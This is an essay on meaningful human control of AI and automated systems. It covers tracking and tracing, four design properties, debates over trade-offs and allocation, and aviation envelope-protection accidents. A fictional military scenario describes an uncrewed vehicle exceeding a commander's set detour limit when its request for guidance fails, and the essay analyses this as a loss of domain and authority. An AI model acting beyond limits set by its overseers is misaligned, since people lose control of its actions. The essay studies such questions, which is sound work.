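# Conflicts among the design properties proposed for meaningful human control of AI

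## The four properties and what they are meant to secure

Meaningful human control is a standard for automated systems, including AI systems. People have it over a system when they control it in a way that lets others properly hold them responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the 2010s debate over autonomous weapons, when many states agreed that people should keep control of lethal force but nobody had a detailed account of what such control consists of. Researchers have since applied the idea to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation.

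Most of the vocabulary for these properties comes from two papers from Delft University of Technology. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions that such control must meet. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021, published in a journal in 2022) turned those conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. They claimed that improving a system on any of the four gives people more meaningful control over it.

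### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We ordinarily hold people responsible for what they knew about and could control. A machine that learns from its surroundings can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap, in which no one can properly be held responsible for harm that an automated system causes.

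*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) illustrates a responsibility gap with the example of a driver using an automated driving system. A carmaker assembled the system from one firm's digital systems and another firm's machine learning, and data from other drivers keep altering how it behaves. One agency sets the technical standards, another regulates traffic and a third licenses the drivers. The car then causes an avoidable crash, and everyone involved can truthfully say that they could not reasonably have predicted it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always excuse themselves this way have less reason to prevent the next crash, and that victims become less likely to receive compensation. They also describe a gap that arises before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty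 to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

A responsibility gap in this sense exists only when no one is responsible, not when responsibility is merely hard to apportion. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, draws the contrast with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. Many people were responsible, from the crew member who left the doors open to the ship's designers, but apportioning the responsibility was very hard. The chapter denies that autonomous systems must produce responsibility gaps, so the premise is contested. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act on a person's behalf, prefers the term "control-gap" because it sees the task as building systems with a morally acceptable level of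 risk rather than finding someone to blame.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to machines by treating an automated system as part of the process through which people decide and act. Each half of the theory then gives a necessary condition for meaningful human control.

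Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Tracking therefore depends on how the system would behave in other situations, which good results so far do not establish. For example, an image classifier unfailingly told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the right feature, it would have to identify both animals correctly across a great variety of backgrounds. Meaningful human control requires the system to respond this reliably both to the morally relevant facts and to changes in the relevant people's reasons.

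The definition does not specify who the relevant people are. They may be designers or legislators, so a system can satisfy tracking without following its operator in every circumstance. Tracking also does not guarantee good conduct. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it does what the commander wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as tracking the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong.

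Tracing is the condition that the system's behaviour can lead back to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. Consider a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. At the moment of the crash he is incapacitated, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew that he would drive. With an automated system the trail may run to other people as well as to earlier times. Somewhere in the design or use of the system there must be a person who meets two requirements:

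- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects.

Tracing requires the same person to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody satisfies the condition, even though nobody intended any misuse. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing is therefore meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to assign blame afterwards.

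### From two conditions to four properties

These conditions give an engineer little to build from. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group drawn from engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design, brainstormed about what would connect the value they wanted (meaningful human control) to the principle that should deliver it (tracking and tracing). They then grouped the ideas by theme and condensed them into four properties. Because the properties came from a structured brainstorm and not an experiment, the case for them rests on the arguments behind them.

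Two invented but realistic cases run through their paper. One is a "conditionally automated" car that can normally complete a whole trip without help, an autonomy that the manufacturer's marketing stresses. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when the car shows a visual message and sounds a loud alarm. The car does not monitor the driver's state. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes Level 2 on the industry's SAE scale as automation of steering and speed under the driver's continuous supervision. In requiring constant supervision, the car fits Level 2 better than the label "conditionally automated" suggests.

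The other case is a hiring system in which applicants record video answers to set questions. An AI scores the answers by correlating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice with traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system lists the applicants who meet it. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation of them. The employer hopes to save money and hire a more diverse staff.

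**The domain property** requires an explicit moral operational design domain and an AI that stays within it. Car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated driving system can function, such as types of road, weather and traffic. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which the system ought to function. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought to be used to drive nails. For the car, the domain would have to include moral reasons such as safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. For the hiring system, it would include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves.

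The property supports the tracing condition because stated limits make people aware of what is morally at stake in the system's actions. It also supports the tracking condition because an AI that stays within those limits responds better to human views of where it belongs. The authors suggest defining the domain through formal models of the environment, reviews of past cases, interviews and workshops. For enforcement, they point to geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area, and envelope protection, which stops pilots from steering an aircraft beyond its operational limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce. The authors mention probabilistic guarantees on outcomes but doubt that these will always hold in real use. Since the boundaries will stay blurred, they want people to decide if and when the system should depart from them.

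**The representation property** requires people and AI to have compatible representations of their joint work. These must cover the task, the division of roles, the setting, each side's abilities and limits, and the moral reasons identified in the domain. The property serves tracking, since a system with a wrong model of what people want cannot respond to their reasons. In the car, it is most important to agree on who has control. If the driver assumes that the car is steering while the software has assigned the steering to the driver, nobody is steering. In hiring, it is most important that applicants, employer and AI agree on what competence means, since "teamwork" and "creativity" mean different things in different jobs.

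One suggested tool is co-active design, a method for working out what people and machines must be able to observe and predict about each other. Interfaces can present complex data in forms that people easily understand. On the machine's side, designers can build in tested models of human behaviour, or use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. The authors doubt that this last technique is enough by itself, because human planning departs systematically from the rationality it assumes.

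**The authority property** requires that the relevant people have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility, without which they would be scapegoats. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time, while authority is what the design permits a person to control. The property follows an ordering from earlier research in which responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. The driver has authority to brake, steer and take over at any moment, but loses the ability to use it if an alarm comes at the last second. An employer who can set the pass mark and make the final choice also has authority, but a manager who merely signs off the AI's recommendations may lose the ability to exercise it.

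This property plausibly bears on both conditions, though Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not assign it to one. A person who can bring the system back into its domain keeps it responsive to reasons, and they insist that whatever the system has the ability and authority to do must trace to someone's responsibility. Their tools include human factors research (to establish what people can realistically do), training, oversight procedures and fallback states for the machine. They also recommend shared control, in which a person and an AI act on the task together, as when both apply force to the same steering wheel.

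**The traceability property** requires explicit links between the AI's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The forward link holds when a person who makes a morally significant decision about the system is aware, at that time, of being responsible for it, even if the AI carries it out. The backward link holds when, for any outcome, the human decisions that led to it can be readily identified. Together the links serve tracing, in a form that may be more demanding than the 2018 version. The extra demand is accepted so that others can inspect the links.

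In the car example, the car recognises an accident, pulls off the road and should then remind the driver of the duty to help any victims. This reminder is a forward link. In hiring, explanations that connect a score to what competence means in the job would help employers and developers see what they are endorsing. A backward link from a wrongly rejected applicant would presumably have to reach both the employer's pass mark and the developers' choice of training data. The main tool is a log of all relevant human decisions on design, use and policy. Another is the values hierarchy, a chart that breaks a broad value down into specific technical requirements.

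### What the authors claim for the properties

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make three claims about the four properties. First, each is necessary "from a design perspective", meaning that a system "completely missing" any one of them is not under meaningful human control. This does not rule out a system that has a property only weakly. Second, the four together are not sufficient, so a system with all of them "may still not be fully under meaningful human control". Third, improving a system to some extent on one or more of the properties "will lead to better tracking or tracing, and therefore, more meaningful human control". Later in the paper they write "tracking and tracing", which is a stronger claim. Neither version includes the condition that the other properties stay unchanged.

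The paper bases its claim about improvement on the nature of the properties. Each is a matter of degree and has several dimensions, so a system can have more or less of it in more than one respect. The paper gives no threshold for how much of each property is enough. According to the paper, determining this would generally take a thorough qualitative analysis of the particular situation, and the metrics would depend on the system. In one later attempt at measurement, George and colleagues used statements that drivers rated from 1 to 10 after a simulated drive. "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" is used to measure the authority property. Other statements cover the representation and traceability properties, but none is assigned to the domain property.

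## Three views on whether the properties fit together

Changing one property of a system usually changes others. If a car displays more information about its plans, for instance, the driver may understand it better but have less attention left for the road. According to the mutual support view, such side effects are mostly good, because each property provides something the others depend on. According to the trade-off view, gaining control means giving up speed or autonomy, and strengthening one property often weakens another. According to the allocation view, these losses arise mainly when a design requires one person to do all the controlling at one moment. Few of the papers from which these views are drawn address the question in quite this form, and some contain arguments for more than one view.

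### Mutual support

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues present the four properties as parts of a single design that would work together. Suppose, for example, that the makers of the supervised car exclude roadworks from its moral domain because the car is bad at predicting how people on foot will move among machinery. The driver then knows that letting the car drive itself through roadworks puts workers at risk, and that the driver must answer for that decision. The driver could not have learned this from a list of suitable lane widths and weather conditions.

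Excluding roadworks from the domain achieves little if the driver believes that the car handles them well. The driver and the car therefore need shared representations, and the paper proposes that both update these whenever the moral reasons behind the domain change. An accurate representation of the car helps the driver tell when it is nearing its limits, and an accurate representation of the driver lets the car allow for the time a distracted person needs to take over. The paper also mentions that, before committing to a decision, an AI might use its own behaviour to test whether a person has noticed what it intends to do.

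This understanding makes intervention possible. Under the authority property, the driver can keep the car within its domain or bring it back. But in the hiring case, a right to overrule the AI's assessments would be worthless if the employer received them only after the selection had finished, however well the employer understood them.

Links between decisions and outcomes then let other people check what happened. A log might show that the car warned of roadworks and the driver carried on, or that the manufacturer had switched the warning off. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect people to think harder about their decisions when others can identify them later. They also expect explanations to improve the other properties. If an explanation of an applicant's score shows that the algorithm's definition of competence differs from the employer's, the developers can revise the domain.

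The paper acknowledges tensions among moral reasons and among stakeholders. Safety and short journeys, for example, may call for different limits on the same car. Its remedy is to involve the people concerned in setting the domain and to communicate the result carefully. It does not discuss any case in which improving one property worsens another.

They also argue that control emerges from the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines. Designers cannot specify every interaction in advance, so they should create conditions in which people and AI tend to interact well. How much control people have must then be judged in context. They hold that even deciding whether an AI has stayed within its moral domain takes more than a yes-or-no check. This makes the mutual support view more plausible, since nobody has to add up scores for the four properties. But it fits poorly with the claim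 that improving any one property yields more control, because improving one part of the arrangement does not guarantee more control overall.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, arrives at a similar picture without citing the four properties. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, together with five neighbouring concepts such as the certification of autonomous systems. From these Calvert derived nine interrelated principles. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The other seven ask designers to:

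- distinguish people close to the system's operation from those who influence it from further away, such as regulators
- treat the technology, its users and the institutions around them as one system
- use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them
- keep updating the technology and the abilities of its users
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
- spell out how person and machine share control or hand it over
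- build in redundancy, so that one failure does not become a catastrophe

The principle of updating best explains how the parts might come to fit together over time. Manufacturers and regulators can deliberately change the technology or the user's role, for example through new software or compulsory training. The user also learns from experience, and a machine that uses AI may too. After a crash, public pressure may lead a regulator to tighten its requirements, and the manufacturer then revises the car and retrains its drivers. On this account, a mismatch between, say, a driver's authority and ability is a fault that the wider system can correct.

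There are two reasons for caution. First, Calvert counts the machine's own learning as a way to improve control, whereas Matthias saw such learning as the origin of the responsibility gap. Learning strengthens control only if people's understanding keeps pace. Second, Calvert selects principles partly for their logical coherence and general acceptability, so it is unsurprising that they fit together. Calvert offers the framework as guidance and warns against following it blindly, since control in practice is often more complex.

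### Trade-offs

The case for trade-offs comes from separate criticisms, most of which concern meaningful human control in general and not the four properties.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who study how soldiers work with robots, argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that control conflicts with autonomy itself. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. The operator needs training, clear information and enough time to understand a situation and act. But armed forces want AI partly because it shortens the time between noticing something and responding to it, and giving the operator time to judge loses some of that advantage. An enemy can also disrupt the radio link that the operator needs to intervene. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to deploy an autonomous system and then limit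 what it can do so that a person can control it.

They would therefore replace control with command. Many Western armies say they follow a philosophy called mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and states the desired result, while subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines. Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, had proposed directives modelled on those that patients write about their future care. Both proposals rely heavily on prior control, in which people tell the system, before it operates, how to act in situations that may arise.

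The argument relies heavily on a fictional story. A unit under fire has a badly wounded soldier and cannot get an aircraft. Its commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes a fast route over open ground, a partly hidden one under trees, and a well-hidden one over steep terrain that might exhaust its energy. The commander chooses the route under the trees, ranks concealment above speed, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey and is within its discretion. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not arrive, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

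Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's larger purpose when it could not ask. Judged by the four properties, the result is more mixed. The vehicle understood the mission and reported its actions, but it went beyond a limit the commander had set, at a time when the commander could not intervene. In effect, the commander gave up some of the domain and authority properties for a better chance of saving the soldier, which may well be the right choice.

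The paper acknowledges that command also has costs. Designers must give the machine enough freedom to be useful while keeping it within guardrails, and they cannot always predict what it will do. Commanders can gain confidence in a machine, but not the mutual trust that mission command requires between people. Greater autonomy may also worsen the shared representation by misleading the people nearby. In another of the paper's examples, a supply vehicle follows the platoon sergeant around because a quirk in its algorithm favours familiar data, and the soldiers could easily mistake this for affection and treat the vehicle like the platoon's dog.

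Much of their objection depends on defining control as direct supervision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required an operator to supervise each action, and a system can satisfy tracking by responding to distal reasons, which are further removed from the action than an operator's immediate intention. A commander's general purpose is one such reason, so meaningful human control in the broad sense already allows for command. This reply does not resolve the conflict with the authority property, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to influence the system throughout its operation, and speed and broken radio links prevent this.

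Hepworth and colleagues also deny that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their deployment. But such a chain can exist without anyone in it satisfying the tracing condition.

A different criticism concerns the role of tracking. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that a system should respond to normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action, and not simply to whatever motivates the people in charge. Some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that all such reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply to everyone. If so, a weapon that responds to its commander's reasons also responds to everybody else's, and its responsiveness does not show that the commander in particular is responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that these theories are incompatible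 with the framework as long as tracking plays an important role in assigning responsibility.

A consequentialist who wanted to keep the rest of the framework could use tracing alone to determine responsibility. Veluwenkamp presents three ways forward for the framework's defenders to choose from, so the argument does not establish that tracing is enough.

If tracing alone settled responsibility, the four properties would no longer contribute to the same thing. A system that kept more strictly to its domain would behave better, but nobody would become more responsible for it unless the stated limits made people more aware of what was at stake. Weakening the links between decisions and outcomes to get better behaviour would be a loss that no amount of tracking could offset. An awkward consequence of this position is that someone could knowingly release a machine that responds to nobody's reasons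 and accept the blame for what it does. We would know whom to hold responsible for the release, but it would be odd to say this person controlled the machine.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that even the right reasons, when weighed against each other, do not always favour a single course of action, and that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. The wounded soldier's evacuation can serve as an example. The fast route is better for the casualty and the hidden ones are better for the rest of the unit, so two reasonable commanders might choose differently. Specifying the moral domain in more detail would not remove the need to choose. The machine must either choose a route itself, which leaves it unclear whose reasons it has tracked, or lose time waiting for a person to choose.

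Trying to prove that people have control can also weaken that control. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, examines teams of human operators and drone swarms in disaster response, and describes how organisations turn principles such as human oversight into audit trails and checklists. These reach the operator as prompts to confirm. The resulting records improve traceability on paper by showing that a person approved each step, but the operator may have lost real authority, with little practical chance to object or to read the situation differently.

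### Allocation

Many of these conflicts arise for one person at one moment, such as the driver when the alarm sounds or the commander whose radio has failed. Defenders of the allocation view think a better division of work can avoid much of this.

*Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, adopts Ben Shneiderman's proposal to treat computer automation and human control as two separate axes. A system can then have a lot of both, whereas on a single axis more of one would always mean less of the other. Designers can also provide too much of either. There is too much automation when the machine takes over morally sensitive tasks that people do better, and too much human control when people do repetitive tasks that the machine does better. For Steen and colleagues, "meaningful" therefore excludes micromanagement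 as well as unthinking approval.

They illustrate this with a fictional peacekeeping mission in which two soldiers use an unarmed drone for reconnaissance. The drone plans its own route, avoids certain areas and flies home if it loses its radio link. A tablet combines the drone's images with information from other databases. One soldier uses this material and their own perception to judge whether the people in view are fighters or civilians, and the team leader makes the decisions. Because the operator does not have to fly the drone, they can give more attention to the judgement that might eventually lead someone to use force.

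Because automation and control are separate axes, both can increase together, but an operator's limited time and attention still constrain this. It is also not always obvious which tasks are morally sensitive. Steen and colleagues point out that a drone flying low over a village can disturb the residents and seem threatening even when it carries no weapon. Handing over the flying, which looks like a technical task, may therefore leave a moral decision to the route planner.

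The Delft group had already suggested tools for dividing work between people and AI. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend allocating tasks according to the values involved as well as each side's abilities. They also mention team design patterns, a graphical language for describing how people and AI will work together. In dynamic task allocation, which applies the idea during operation, the AI keeps the less morally sensitive decisions and passes the more sensitive ones to a person, who can override the allocation. TNO and Delft researchers have tested designs of this kind in experiments.

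Longo distributes control across an organisation as well as between operator and machine. This is hard to avoid with a swarm, because many drones coordinate among themselves and no operator can direct each one. The drones can navigate and map on their own while people control the mission's purpose, boundaries and morally significant classifications, and review what happened. Longo cites the requirement that responsibility match a person's actual ability and authority, and gives an example of how an organisation might apply it.

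| Role | Main responsibility | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Showing operators how uncertain the information is | Design reviews, tests and technical audits |
| Operator | Interpreting the swarm's output and deciding when to intervene | Mission logs and reviews afterwards |
| Mission commander | Setting lawful aims and acceptable risks, and authorising deployment | Authorisation procedures and debriefs |
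| Organisation | Training people, assigning roles and evaluating the system | Compliance reviews and audits |

Spreading control over time matters because some moral choices are made before any operator acts. Longo gives the example of a drone system that prioritises casualties by signs such as heavy bleeding and whether a person can walk. Whoever wrote the sorting protocol had already judged who should get help first. An operator who sees only the resulting list cannot easily undo those judgements, so control has to extend to the people who set the criteria.

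Military practice offers a precedent. Both Longo and Calvert draw on Merel Ekelhof's 2019 analysis of targeting, in which different people find, assess and engage a target and nobody controls the whole process. Calvert also describes a proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini to vary the kind of human control with the mission. They propose "if-then" rules, in which the "if" part describes what a weapon is to do, where and how, and the "then" part states what a person must do in that case. Calvert's own framework, which includes regulators, designers and trainers, fits the allocation view as much as the mutual support view.

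The allocation view also sets a lower standard for the individual operator. Longo adopts the philosopher Maureen Sie's idea that people can be responsible without continuous, deliberate control over what they do, provided they recognise relevant reasons, respond suitably in their role, and receive praise, blame or correction over time, much as road users do. This is a more realistic standard for someone supervising a swarm. But if the conflicts ease only because the standard is lower, the allocation view has not shown that the original requirements were compatible.

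A harder problem is that dividing control can create the responsibility gap it is meant to close. Longo describes how designers, testers and operators can each pass the blame to someone else after something goes wrong. If engineers answer for the information and commanders answer for the mission, each could also meet only half of what tracing requires, like the programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 weapon example. Longo still requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand the system and its possible effects. But naming an institution may not satisfy the tracing condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote for individual people.

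Longo does not expect a good allocation to remove every difficulty, and argues that the most pressing problems arise where interfaces, organisations and public policy meet. An alert that designers chose for convenience can become standard procedure and later shape what investigators expect of an operator. Allocation may therefore move some conflicts from the operator to the points where one group depends on another's work.

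### Where the views part

Whether a gain on any one property gives people more control depends on five questions, which the three views would answer differently.

1. Can a system keep to firm limits and still let people depart from them? On the mutual support view, limits help people to see when they should step in. The story of the evacuation suggests that strict limits could also block a justified exception.

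2. Do people who understand a system well stay alert and feel responsible for it? An accurate picture of the car should prepare a driver to take over, but a driver who knows how rarely the car fails has less reason to keep watching.

3. Can people make decisions traceable without using up the time they need to judge them? Explanations and confirmation prompts compete for the operator's attention, unless other people can do most of that work before or after the operation.

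4. Who should have authority when the system performs better than the person? Authority should not exceed ability, which favours the machine, yet only people can bear responsibility. Mary Cummings, whose work Calvert discusses, argued in 2019 that designers should certify machines for tasks at which they outperform people. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, exercised at a distance.

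5. Does dividing decisions between people and AI resolve these conflicts or only move them? The allocation view needs the person who receives the morally sensitive decisions to have enough time and understanding to make them well, and it needs someone to have sorted those decisions correctly in the first place.

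## A bounded domain against the operator's power to override

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend enforcing the domain property with envelope protection, a technique from aviation in which software blocks commands that would take an aircraft beyond set limits, such as those on bank angle or speed. In the same passage they argue that people, not the AI, must decide "if and when" the system should leave its domain. But a pilot cannot make that decision if the software blocks the pilot's commands.

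The tension arises partly because it is unclear whether the limits apply only to the AI or also to the person using it. As stated, the property requires the AI to stay within the domain, which leaves a person free to go beyond it by hand. The practical advice that accompanies it, however, is to constrain the whole human-AI system, including the person.

Proposals for weapons usually restrict only the machine. Calvert describes three policies from Amoroso and Tamburrini. Under boxed autonomy, a person confines the weapon to a set area of operation. Under denied autonomy, a person controls every critical event, and under supervised autonomy, people watch the weapon constantly and intervene when necessary. In envelope protection, by contrast, a machine limits what the person can do. Some surgical robots similarly constrain or correct the surgeon's movements.

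### Three ways to enforce a limit

A car might have a top speed of 130 km/h built into its domain. Its driver might want to go faster when taking a badly injured passenger to hospital at night on an empty motorway.

With a hard limit, the software passes on the driver's request only up to the cap, however hard the driver presses the pedal. This is the strongest form of the domain property, since the limit is explicit and the car always keeps to it. The driver has no authority to exceed the cap, so cannot fairly be blamed for the lost minutes. Whoever set the cap has to answer for them, which leaves no responsibility gap as long as that person understood that the cap would also apply in emergencies.

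With a soft limit, the pedal stiffens at 130 km/h, but a driver who presses hard enough can go faster. The driver keeps the authority to act on an unusual reason. The resistance also makes the driver aware that they are leaving the domain, and this awareness is part of the domain property's purpose. But the car no longer reliably stays within its limits, and drivers may get used to pushing past the resistance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a similar adaptation in drivers who speed when the car helps them steer.

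In the third design, the car holds its speed and sends a request to a control centre, where an operator can lift the cap. The car leaves its domain only with permission, so the limit is firm but still allows for good reasons to exceed it. But this moves authority from the driver, who can see the passenger, to an operator who knows only what the car transmits. Referral also takes time, and designers have to decide in advance whether the car keeps to its limit or exceeds it when nobody answers. In the story of the battlefield evacuation, the vehicle's request for guidance did not arrive and it exceeded its limit anyway.

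### Whose reasons the limit tracks

These designs differ in whose reasons the system follows. In 2020 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a scale, summarised by Calvert, that orders reasons by their distance from the system's behaviour. Distal reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy, and proximal reasons explain how it carries the strategy out. The scale runs from society's values and norms at the distal end to a driver's reasons for steering or braking at the proximal end.

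Under a hard limit, the car will not exceed 130 km/h, whatever the driver intends. If the regulator decided that 120 km/h was safer, the manufacturer would change the software and the car would slow down. The hard limit thus tracks the regulator's distal reasons by blocking the driver's proximal ones. It can satisfy the tracking condition, which does not require the relevant person to be the operator, while weakening the authority property.

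Even this may overstate the case for the hard limit. The regulator presumably also wants injured people to reach hospital quickly. The cap simplifies the regulator's reasons to suit ordinary journeys, and in an emergency the driver's judgement may match what the regulator would want better than the cap does. A soft limit would then track the distal reasons more closely, if the driver judges well.

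### Qantas 72: protection against a danger that did not exist

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. In this aircraft the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In their usual mode, called normal law, the computers also keep the aircraft within set limits. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers can push the nose down to prevent this.

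Three independent units supplied the angle to the computers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers normally used the average from units 1 and 2. If either value differed greatly from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled most errors very effectively. But a fault in unit 1 produced repeated false spikes, and the method could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

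Two minutes after the fault began, the computers suddenly pitched the aircraft 8.4 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back on his stick immediately, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. The pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A milder one followed less than three minutes later, and again the stick had no effect for at least two seconds. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

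During those seconds the protection did not track anyone's reasons. Airbus had designed it to prevent stalls, but the aircraft was not about to stall, and the captain wanted to fly level. Like the image classifier that responded to snow instead of wolves, the computers were responding to a reading that usually indicates danger but did not in this case.

The captain was better placed than the computers to detect this. His display took its data from unit 1, and he had noticed the airspeed and altitude on it fluctuating. He was already relying on the standby instruments and the first officer's display when the nose dropped. The crew also had the authority to switch off the air data from unit 1, but they lacked the information they needed to use that authority, because the fault message they had received concerned the other part of the unit, which measures the aircraft's own motion.

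A soft limit might have let the captain recover sooner, though perhaps not soon enough to prevent many injuries. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, and he could react only once the nose had started to fall.

The accident is weak evidence against hard limits in general. The ATSB found no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate that the certification rules allowed for a failure of this severity. That figure does not measure how many stalls the protection prevented. Airbus later redesigned how the computers process the angle of attack. The accident does show that a hard limit depends on the system correctly determining where it is in relation to the limit. When the system gets this wrong, the operator needs a way to stop it.

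After certain failures, Airbus's flight computers switch to alternate law, which removes some protections, including the one against high angles of attack. After further failures, they switch to direct law, which has no envelope protection and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the pilot's inputs. The limits are therefore hard only while the computers detect no such failures. The Qantas aircraft switched to alternate law three seconds after the second pitch-down began, after people had already been injured.

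### US Airways 1549: protection that helped and limited the pilot

Three months later, on 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese after taking off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

About ten seconds after the bird strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity. The checklist placed this step later, and the crew never reached it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the aircraft would have dropped out of normal law if the captain had not started the unit. By departing from the checklist, he kept the software's stall protection.

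He needed that protection because in the last 200 feet the aircraft was flying 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a suitable margin above a stall, although he believed he was safely above it. A spoken low-speed warning would normally have alerted him, but the software gave priority to the alarms about approaching the ground. Just before touchdown he pulled the stick fully back to raise the nose and soften the impact. The computers reduced the effect of his command, even though the angle of attack was still about 3.5 degrees below the maximum of 17.5. The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, which damaged the fuselage.

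In *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, says bluntly that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB is more favourable to the protection. It points out that the captain could pull fully back without risk of stalling, and it attributes the difficulty of the flare partly to the low speed. It also holds that the aircraft gave its maximum performance in the circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with the unused 3.5 degrees unless it means the maximum that the software permitted.

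Later simulations suggest that speed mattered more than those last few degrees. Pilots aimed for a descent angle of no more than about half a degree when they reached the water, but in 11 of 12 usable attempts the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. On the accident flight it was 3.4 degrees. The one pilot who succeeded approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and then let the aircraft slow down.

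A soft limit would have let the captain use part of the remaining margin, but he would have had to avoid a stall himself, and he did not realise how slowly he was flying. This is a good argument for keeping the limit hard. The NTSB recommended teaching pilots that the software may weaken their inputs, which Airbus's training had not covered, but it did not propose a way for them to override the limit.

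The captain did not want to stall just above a river, so the maximum angle did not block anything he wanted to do. He lost authority in the margin below it, where the software had begun to intervene but the aircraft had not yet reached a dangerous angle. Designers need such a margin because measurements and reactions are imperfect, but a wider margin will more often block commands that would have been safe.

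### Handing back control at the edge of the domain

For automated cars, a strict domain creates a different problem. The human driver is responsible outside the operational design domain, so an AI that keeps to its domain must stop driving or return control when conditions change. Heavy rain or confusing road markings may cause the car to leave its domain, and they also make driving harder for people. The driver receives control when their ability may be lowest, because they have lost track of the traffic or, over the years, some of their skill. Under the authority property, the driver's authority and responsibility should not exceed their ability.

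Narrowing the domain can make this worse. If a manufacturer excludes every situation in which its car performs poorly, the car drives more safely within its domain, which is an improvement by the domain property alone. But the car also reaches the edge of its domain more often, and the driver has to take over each time.

The two flights give some idea of how long a takeover can last. On US Airways 1549, the captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike. Investigators later used simulators to test whether he could have returned to an airport. Pilots who turned back immediately landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable attempts. In one further attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow time for a crew to recognise the loss of thrust and decide what to do, and did not reach the runway. A single attempt proves little, but even the successful pilots knew in advance what would happen.

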